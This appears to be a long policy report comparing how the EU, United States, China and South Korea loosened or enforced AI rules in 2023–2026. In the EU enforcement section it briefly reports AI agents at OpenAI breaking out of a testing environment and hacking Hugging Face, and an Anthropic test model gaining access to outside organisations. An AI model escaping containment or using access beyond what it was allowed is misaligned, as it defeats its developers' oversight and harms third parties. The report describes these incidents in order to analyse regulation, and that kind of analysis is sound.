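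| Documents | A "model card" listing size, intended use, limits and test results | Technical documentation covering similar ground, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
| Supervision | A body that could write guidelines and check model cards | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate models |
| Penalties | None at first, and perhaps some later if breaches kept recurring | Fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales, starting a year after the duties |

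The three governments lost on tiers and on binding duties, the two points they pressed hardest. Parts of their approach remain in the code, the documentation and the year without fines. The exemption for open-source models also suits Mistral, although the governments didn't ask for it in their paper.

The three governments' opposition to tiers is puzzling, because a developer behind the frontier gains when only its rivals pay to comply. Parliament had first wanted to bind only the major developers, most of them American. According to Verdict, the governments thought that exempting smaller European companies could make customers trust those companies less. They may also have expected Mistral to reach the upper tier. Either way, the light rules they proposed would have helped OpenAI as much as Mistral.

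The paper meets some of the four tests for a race to the bottom. It would have weakened rules that negotiators had already agreed, and the three governments behind it wanted to help their own developers. But this was favouritism rather than a response to looser rules abroad, since the United States and China had both added rules on AI that year. The attempt mostly failed because, as with REACH, the governments couldn't pass the law by themselves.

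### The champions ask for a pause

The EU AI Champions Initiative is a business group, not a government programme. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that has invested in Mistral, leads it. The group launched in February 2025 at the AI summit that President Macron hosted in Paris. On 3 July it sent the Commission an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk duties, due in August 2026, and the general-purpose duties, due within a month. It complained that the code explaining the general-purpose duties had not yet come out.

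The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reported that 46 executives had signed the letter, and the EU AI Champions Initiative now lists 58 names. Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, both signed. Most of the others lead manufacturers, banks, retailers and start-ups that mainly use AI, such as Airbus, BNP Paribas and Carrefour. The signatories argued that the rules endangered "the development of European champions" and every industry's ability to use AI at the scale that global competition required.

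The Commission refused and said it would keep to the legal deadlines, according to ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*. Delaying the general-purpose duties was the part of the request that mattered most to Mistral, but they started on 2 August 2025 as planned.

Mistral also signed the code of practice within a month of asking for the delay. Kroet (2025) reported that it was among the first 26 signatories, along with Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signing commits Mistral to less than it does OpenAI, because the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

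The companies that stayed out were foreign. Meta refused to sign, Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and TechInformed found no Chinese developers on the first list. They must still obey the Act, but they have to show compliance another way.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission gave way within five months and proposed delaying the high-risk duties. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had opposed a delay and pressed for the missing technical standards, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. The proposal came in November 2025 as part of a package of changes to digital law. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start.

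| Part of the Act | Before | After | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 | Weaker for 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 | Weaker for 12 months |
| AI in machinery | Covered by the Act's high-risk duties | Covered by machinery law, which the Commission must update by August 2028 | Depends on the new machinery rules |
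| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it | Weaker |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No specific ban on systems that make them | Ban on such systems | Stronger |
| AI Office's powers over finished products | Products built on a developer's own model | Also products from companies in the same group, and AI inside very large platforms | Stronger, if the office has enough staff |

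The delay will have effects after it ends, because the Act exempts systems already on sale when its duties begin. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting those duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Under the old timetable, it would have had to launch the tool by the start of August 2026 to qualify. The Omnibus therefore extends the exemption to products launched over another 16 months.

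EU legislators said they delayed the rules because the compliance standards were late and some countries had not set up enforcement authorities. The standards were indeed late. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* reports that a standard on quality management reached public consultation only in October 2025, and that standards-writers were unlikely to finish the set before late 2026. In the invented case, Norland similarly postponed its audits because nobody had agreed how to carry them out. But the Commission could have written temporary specifications instead, so the late standards didn't force it to choose a delay of this length.

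Competition was also a motive. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report on Europe's economy that the EU was losing the AI race to the United States and China, and suggested pausing the Act. The Omnibus cites competitiveness as a reason for some of its changes. But Draghi was mainly worried about foreign companies' lead, and a government can react to a rival's lead without reacting to the rival's rules, so the motive test is only partly met.

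The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* calls the package deregulation and says large technology companies lobbied heavily for it. It quotes Alexandra Geese, a member of the European Parliament, who said the plans would dismantle Europeans' protection "for the benefit of U.S. tech giants". More than 120 civil society groups also objected. Much of their criticism concerned data protection changes that the Commission proposed in the same package but that aren't part of the AI regulation that took effect in July. Parliament and the member governments restored some AI duties that the Commission had wanted to drop, and added the ban on sexual deepfakes.

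Mistral gained little from the Omnibus. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the general-purpose duties, which are the ones that bind Mistral as a model developer, stayed in force. The delay helps anyone who sells AI for hiring, lending or policing, whether European or American, and the machinery change helps Europe's machine builders. The signatories who gained from their 2025 letter were mostly industrial companies. Mistral may benefit indirectly if those companies buy more AI while the rules are lighter.

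The Omnibus also does not clearly meet the remaining tests for a race to the bottom. Nothing suggests that the United States or China loosened its rules because Europe had delayed its own. Most of the harm from the delay will also fall on people in the EU, such as job applicants whom an unchecked program wrongly rejects.

### The Commission's new powers

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and access to models, and can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out the procedure, in force since 10 August, including how the Commission appoints independent experts to examine a model.

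The AI Office soon had reason to use these powers. During the summer, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model that Anthropic was testing gained access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies disclosed the incidents and voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The European Commission says that on 9 October it also called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models escaping control.

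Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027 (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Any case would depend on whether the Act covers a laboratory's own tests, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers disagree. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strictest rules would not cover some of frontier developers' most dangerous work. That gap would come from the Act's original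 text, not from the Omnibus.

### Do the rules fall harder on foreign companies?

The heavier duties fall mainly on American developers because most frontier companies are American. The known inquiries also concern two American companies, but both had admitted that their models broke into other organisations' systems, which is enough to explain the inquiries. Virkkunen said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

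Mistral would be a better test of even-handedness. Its legal website classifies Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, as a general-purpose model without systemic risk. If that is right, Mistral doesn't have to run the tests and report the incidents that the Act requires of OpenAI. Whether it is right depends on how much computing power Mistral used in training and how capable the model is, and the Commission has the power to check both.

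A more immediate question is whether Mistral meets the duty to summarise training content, which covers every developer, including those that release open models. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data, and the European Open Source AI Index found no information about the data behind Large 3. Neither was a legal audit, and Mistral does publish a documentation file for the model. A summary can also meet the Act's requirement and still tell researchers little. But the Commission could start checking by reading the file, and it doesn't need to wait for an accident before asking questions.

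The maximum fine can take a larger share of a small company's sales than a large one's. The limit is 3 per cent of annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to any company that sells less than €500 million a year. A developer with sales of €100 million could in theory lose 15 per cent of them, five times the share that a large company could lose. The Commission can set any fine below the maximum, though, and may be more lenient with a small European company.

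The Commission has a reason to be sympathetic to AI developers, because it both promotes and regulates their industry. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, from October 2025, announces EU-wide competitions to develop frontier models. Virkkunen also oversees enforcement of the Act. The AI Office has invited European developers to present their products to a network that helps businesses adopt AI, and an EU-backed fund co-led Mistral's September funding round. Similar dual mandates failed in American and Japanese nuclear regulation, although the Commission answers to 27 governments, most of which have no stake in Mistral.

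Weak enforcement could come from a lack of staff as easily as from favouritism. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Virkkunen's answer to a parliamentary question reported by Agence Europe. If 5 to 15 companies face the heavier duties, that is about three to eight safety officials for each, while the companies employ thousands of people.

### Has the Act spread abroad?

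Several governments have passed or drafted laws that resemble the AI Act's high-risk rules. Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that, like the Act, bans some uses of AI and puts extra duties on risky ones. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that sorts AI systems by risk, and South Korea's law has a comparable category of "high-impact" AI. The resemblance is weaker evidence of EU influence than it looks, because these governments also had domestic reasons to act and regulators were sorting products by risk long before the AI Act. Researchers could compare many countries to test why they copied REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, but there are still too few AI laws for a similar test.

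Fewer governments have copied the rules on general-purpose models. California's SB 53 puts duties on large developers, but University of Turku researcher Xiaotong Sun links it to the state's record of pioneering technology law, not to the EU.

The Omnibus probably slows the spread of the high-risk rules to other countries. An exporter that needn't comply until December 2027 has no reason yet to ask its own government for similar rules. Other governments also can't learn from rules that nobody has had to follow yet. If they postpone their own high-risk duties and cite Europe's delay, the Omnibus will look much more like the start of a race to the bottom.

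There is little direct evidence that companies choose to apply the Act outside Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic follow published safety policies everywhere, but both adopted them in 2023, before legislators had finished the Act. The code of practice has signatories from outside the EU, including Canada's champion, Cohere, but signing shows only that a company intends to obey European law in Europe. Meta instead withheld some models from Europe, which protects Europeans from those models but changes nothing elsewhere.

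The general-purpose rules could still have a large effect abroad, because developers normally train one model for every market. The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic could reach further, since the Commission is asking whether models run in environments they can't escape. If it made the companies improve those environments as a condition of selling in Europe, it would change how they work in their American laboratories, and people everywhere would be safer from escapes.

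American officials have pressed the EU to loosen its rules since early 2025. Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive" European regulation that February, and in August the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. The Heinrich Böll Foundation mentions rumours that the two sides have discussed amending the Act, but notes that EU officials deny any other country influenced the Omnibus.

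American pressure doesn't explain the changes very well. The duties for general-purpose AI weigh most on American frontier developers, yet they took effect on schedule, as did the Commission's power to fine. The duties that the EU postponed matter more to European manufacturers, banks and employers, although the delay also helps American suppliers of high-risk software. Pressure may work better on enforcement, where officials can drag out an investigation or settle for a promise without changing the law. So far the Commission has only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. A fine would give Washington a specific grievance to raise in trade talks.

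## What have the United States and China done to their AI rules?

American officials press Europe to loosen its AI rules, and the United States has few federal AI rules of its own. Congress has never passed a safety law for advanced AI, so federal policy rests on presidential orders, which a new president can cancel immediately. China has binding rules, and many companies there must pass a government check before they open a chatbot to the public. But Chinese regulators softened those rules in 2023, between the draft and the final text. Both countries have developers at or near the frontier, so looser frontier rules help them directly.

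### Washington cancels its own order

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. The order gave officials no new power to stop a release.

President Donald Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement aimed at existing policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation", a phrase the AI Now Institute quotes in its critical account of the change. The revocation weakened US rules by ending the order's reporting requirements for developers.

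A foreign rival probably didn't prompt the revocation of Biden's AI executive order. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, citing lost innovation and "Radical Leftwing ideas" and not mentioning China in that passage. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed American investors, on the day of the revocation, too late to have caused it.

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which about 60 governments, including China's, supported. The statement called for AI to be safe, open and ethical, among other things, but it was not binding, so declining to sign it changed no rules.

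The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists measures that include removing regulations and considering a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. The plan also calls for testing AI systems for national security threats, and law firm Skadden's summary, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), points to its export controls and security screening. Officials were easing domestic rules for American developers while further restricting foreign access to their technology.

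### The attempts to override state laws

The United States had no federal AI law to loosen, so the administration's allies targeted state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. *A Dangerous Plan to ‘Win’ the AI Race is Circulating*, a Washington Post opinion article by New York University researchers, counted 107 AI laws that 41 states had enacted the year before. It accepted that companies find one uniform law easier to follow, but objected that Congress was offering no federal rules in exchange. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

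Supporters tried to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill that autumn, but failed again. Trump had urged them on, writing in November that without a single federal standard China would "easily catch us in the AI race". In December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

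A president can't repeal a state's law, so the administration still needed Congress. The White House (2026) published a policy framework asking Congress to override state AI laws that place undue burdens on developers, while leaving states free to protect children. Congress hasn't done so. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026).

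### California, New York and Illinois

State legislators passed the only American laws written for frontier developers. According to the AI Now Institute, California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest companies. Much of the industry fought it, and eight Democratic members of Congress warned that it could hurt the state's "innovation economy". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, then signed a lighter bill, SB 53, a year later.

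| Law | In force from | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

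New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold, compared with up to 3 per cent under the EU's AI Act. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits.

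Each of these laws requires something more than California's does, which looks like a small race to the top. But New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a weaker bill than the one her legislature had passed in June 2025. The legislature's version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul brought the bill closer to California's law, so the spread of California's approach lowered New York's standard.

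The pattern also resembles the one for car exhaust, where Vermont had no car industry to protect. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, whose governor vetoed the strictest bill. Illinois, which has no frontier developer to lose, passed the strictest of the three state laws. Three laws are too few to establish the pattern, and enforcement has barely begun. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will matter for AI policy well outside the state.

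### Asking the G20 not to regulate

In September 2026 the administration took its case to the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, whose technology ministers met in North Carolina. A White House official had said that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the meeting that governments "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, asked the same governments to set up safety testing, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*.

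All G20 members agreed to the American proposal on 2 September. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) described it as calling on them to avoid new regulatory bodies, but the agreed text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), is milder. Under it, governments should apply existing law first, write new rules only for gaps, and weigh the cost of delaying a technology. The text has no clause against new regulators, does not mention AI by name, and leaves each member to make its own policy. The EU, South Korea and China could all sign it without repealing anything.

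The request doesn't fit the simple theory of a race. In the game between Norland and Sudland, a lax government gains most when its rival stays strict, but Washington asked everyone to be lax. This is probably because American developers sell almost everywhere, so strict rules abroad cost them money whatever the rules at home. A government with dominant exporters can gain by spreading weak standards, much as a government with a large consumer market can spread strict ones.

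### The laboratories ask for a slowdown

The heads of the American champions soon asked for the opposite. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He proposed that developers accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, and that democracies coordinate their safety standards and negotiate with China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis backed him, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed.

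Trump refused, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He called the companies' fears a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them.

Companies can have good reasons to seek regulation, since an enforced rule leaves every developer better off in some of the races that Han and colleagues modelled. Amodei argued that one company acting alone would not be enough. But David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought early leaders wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals and feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

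Some evidence supports Sacks's suspicion that commercial interest shaped what Anthropic wanted. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already in Congress and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model harder. But on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the training of its next model by at least six weeks, which a company trying only to shut out rivals would have little reason to do.

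Either way, the dispute shows that a government can insist on looser rules than its champions want. Developers' lobbying alone can't explain that. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all the developers, agreed with the president that the risks were overblown.

### Voluntary promises

The White House has taken some steps to oversee AI companies. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). In June, Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether to have new models reviewed. An August framework lets the government see a model up to 30 days before release but does not cover models that anyone can download (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Officials kept the framework's contents confidential, and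 a group of advocates protested this in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

On 29 September, two weeks after Trump had called the danger a hoax, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with him at the White House. They promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vance said at the signing that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

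In December the companies agreed to dates for carrying out their promises. By the end of the year each must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each must have minimum internal standards, and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also write the standards and choose the auditors, which creates some of the same weaknesses as letting Boeing's employees certify its aircraft.

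American policy is therefore laxer on paper than in practice. In June 2026 the government barred two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar explains that the government had to use export control law because no AI safety law existed. This informal power can stop a dangerous model quickly, but it also lets officials treat one company more harshly than another without justifying the difference under a published rule.

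### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains how they differ.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who evaluates models | What sets it apart |
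|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for harm to third parties, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

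None of the three would override stronger state laws, though the White House and its allies had spent the previous year and a half trying to do so. In September, ARI and other groups had asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed, as federal pollution law allows in many cases.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for, because it would let the government require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, longer than the six to twelve months in his warning. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto any of the bills, and only one has a Republican sponsor.

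### The Pentagon punishes a champion

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon went further than rejecting a company's advice. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation, which Congress created mainly to guard against foreign sabotage, keeps a company out of defence work. Within hours of the talks breaking down, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained comparable limits.

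The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

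The government did not loosen any public rule when it insisted that Anthropic remove its limits, because those limits were terms of a contract. But it showed every developer that a safety limit can lose it a customer. The government could insist because it had several champions. With only one, it would have had to give way or do without the model. Rivalry with other governments may have made officials less patient, but the argument they won in court was about who controls a weapon's software, not about what China allows.

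### China's 2023 rules, clause by clause

On 11 April 2023, just over four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. The final version, which came out in July and took effect on 15 August, changed most of the clauses that had worried developers.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
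|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI to serve the public | Services to the public only, with an explicit exemption for research and internal use |
| Training data | Companies must be able to guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
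| Forbidden answers that slip through | Filter them, and retrain the model within three months so that they don't recur | Stop them, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month limit |
| Check before launch | Every service to the public | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Identity | Users must give their real names | No such clause |
| Overuse | Protect all users from addiction | Protect children |
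| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No separate fine, but warnings, suspension and penalties under other laws |
| Politics | Content must reflect "core socialist values" | Kept |

Some of these changes corrected duties nobody could meet. No developer can guarantee that billions of web pages are true, just as Eastern European factories couldn't meet the pollution limits their governments had adopted for show. Other changes gave up real protection, especially the exemption for research and internal use. These rules don't apply if a Chinese laboratory trains a dangerous model and runs it only inside the company. Lawyers see a similar gap in the EU's Act.

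The list of signatories suggests that China revised its draft rules partly to promote its AI industry. The internet regulator issued the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in signing the final text, including the state planning commission and the ministries of science and of industry, which exist partly to promote technology. They added clauses that encourage companies to share computing power and build public sets of training data. The final text puts equal weight on development and security.

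China can't have softened its rules in response to foreign deregulation, because there was none to follow. In the months between the two versions, the White House was summoning AI executives to discuss safety, and it secured voluntary commitments from seven companies days after China's final text appeared. A more obvious worry for Chinese officials was that their companies had no product to match ChatGPT. The softening therefore looks like help for domestic developers who were behind.

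Even the final text was stricter than earlier Chinese law, and its main check has force, as the delay to Baidu's ERNIE Bot showed. Under technical requirements published in 2024, a company must test its model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should refuse. These tests deal mostly with political content, discrimination and privacy. The same document mentions self-replication and help with weapons only as long-term risks that deserve attention, so China's strictness is weak evidence of how it handles the dangers that worry Amodei.

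### How state-backed firms fared

State backing does not seem to have exempted Chinese developers from the check. The first group of chatbots cleared for the public, at the end of August 2023, came from private companies such as Baidu and ByteDance and from two state research bodies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhipu, a start-up that later took money from several city governments, was in the same group. The state-owned telephone companies were cleared in later rounds, though they may have applied later. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

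Equal treatment at market entry doesn't rule out favouritism afterwards. Chinese regulators announce campaigns against misused AI and report how many products they have dealt with, but most of the products they name are small apps, and outsiders can't compare how often they inspect state-backed and private developers. Shanxi's power companies escaped punishment through this kind of favouritism, under rules that formally applied to everyone.

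### The AI law that left the agenda

China's 2023 rules are regulations that officials can revise quickly. A full AI law would need the national legislature's approval and would bind the ministries. In June 2023 and again in 2024, the State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law among the bills it planned to submit. In 2025 the cabinet dropped it from the list and promised only to advance legislation for AI's "healthy development".

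The Chinese government filled part of the gap with narrower measures. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images and sound. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, adds a general article on AI that combines support for research with safety supervision.

The law's disappearance is the only episode in China that could be a response to American loosening, since it came four months after Trump revoked Biden's order. But it also came four months after DeepSeek's success, which gave officials confidence in Chinese developers and a reason not to burden them. The cabinet gave no explanation in its plan, and the timing fits both accounts equally well.

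On 3 November 2026, China's state planning commission announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Nobody has published a text of the law or a date for it. The commission is responsible for industrial growth, so a law it shapes may be as accommodating as the final rules of 2023. The announcement still went in the opposite direction from American policy, and the American refusal to regulate had evidently not persuaded China to do the same.

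### Rules or capabilities?

American officials who argue for light regulation nearly always cite what Chinese developers can do. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports Sacks's June 2026 warning that overregulation could erase a US lead of six to nine months. Trump's remarks on state laws and on the slowdown also concerned who was ahead. Vance came closest to citing Chinese policy when he asked, in a May 2025 New York Times interview, whether China would pause if the United States did, but he was guessing about China's pace. None of them argued that China had relaxed a safety rule and that the United States had to match it.

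Vance in Paris and Musk at the G20 meeting both complained about strict European regulation, because it binds American companies. China objects to the American rules that deny it advanced chips, and has responded with more money for domestic suppliers. On safety, its government has sought a leading role in writing international rules. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Euronews, 2026) describes China as building a rival governance body, and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI as it was with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

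The reasons officials give are imperfect evidence of their motives. If lax Chinese rules helped DeepSeek catch up by a month, and the United States then loosened its own rules because its lead had shrunk, it would be responding to China's rules even if officials never mentioned them. But the main American loosening came before DeepSeek's success, and the main Chinese loosening came while the US government was asking its companies for more safety. Each government seems to have been watching the other country's models rather than its rules.

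This matters for any attempt at an agreement, because a strict Chinese law would do little to change the minds of American officials who focus on how many months ahead the United States is, unless the law also slowed Chinese developers and Washington could see that it had.

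## Do governments that sponsor AI developers regulate them less?

Unlike the United States and China, most governments that sponsor an AI developer have no frontier developer to protect. South Korea is a more typical sponsor, and the clearest case of one ministry both supporting and regulating developers. Its Ministry of Science and ICT decides which developers receive state computing power and enforces the AI Basic Act, the country's main AI law, which binds those developers.

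### South Korea's two-sided ministry

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills, on 26 December 2024 with overwhelming support from both main parties (Choi, *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*). It took effect on 22 January 2026. Lawmakers boast that 80 to 90 per cent of it promotes the industry (Seungmin Helen Lee, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). Since July, an amendment has also directed public bodies to give AI products priority consideration (Edaily, *Six months of the AI Basic Act*, 2026, in Korean).

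The rest of the Act is regulatory, and *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes three sets of duties. Companies must label generated content that people could mistake for real. They have extra duties for "high-impact" systems, which make important decisions in areas such as energy, transport and finance. Developers of "high-performance" models, the Act's term for frontier models, must meet safety requirements.

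These duties have little force yet. For at least a year, the ministry is advising companies instead of investigating or fining them. The only exceptions are cases such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the country, according to Digital Today. In early December 2026, the government had not decided whether to extend this grace period beyond January. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), while leasing the chips that the ministry provides to each team in its model contest costs more than 1,000 times as much. The ministry's power to suspend a service that endangers safety, described by the law firm Cooley (2026), is a stronger threat.

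Officials also kept the Act's reach narrow. The Act lets the government add to its list of high-impact uses by decree (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*), but the ministry's draft decree added none. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, by Min, a privacy lawyer, also quotes ministry documents that promised an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

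The draft set the threshold for high-performance models at 10^26 training operations, the same figure as in President Biden's revoked order. A Korean team that used its 1,000 chips for all six months of a contest round would reach less than a sixth of that, assuming each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second. In January officials believed that no model in the world met the Act's criteria, which don't depend on computing power alone. The frontier rules didn't bind the contest's developers, so they gained nothing from weak enforcement of those rules.

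That could change in 2027. If a single developer received all 10,000 chips in the larger programme planned for March, it could reach 10^26 operations in under four months, even if the new chips were no faster than the current ones. The grace period could end only two months before the programme starts. If the government then extended the grace period or raised the threshold, it would be directly helping its own champion.

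### Is the ministry favouring anyone?

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, ran LG AI Research until President Lee Jae Myung chose him for the job in June 2025 (Ahn, 2025, *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*). LG's team had the lowest benchmark score of the four contestants but survived the August 2026 cut, while Motif, which had the highest score, was eliminated. The Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyunghoon, Minister of Science Nominee* reports that Bae responded to conflict-of-interest concerns by saying that no single company could build a national AI ecosystem and that he owned no Korean shares.

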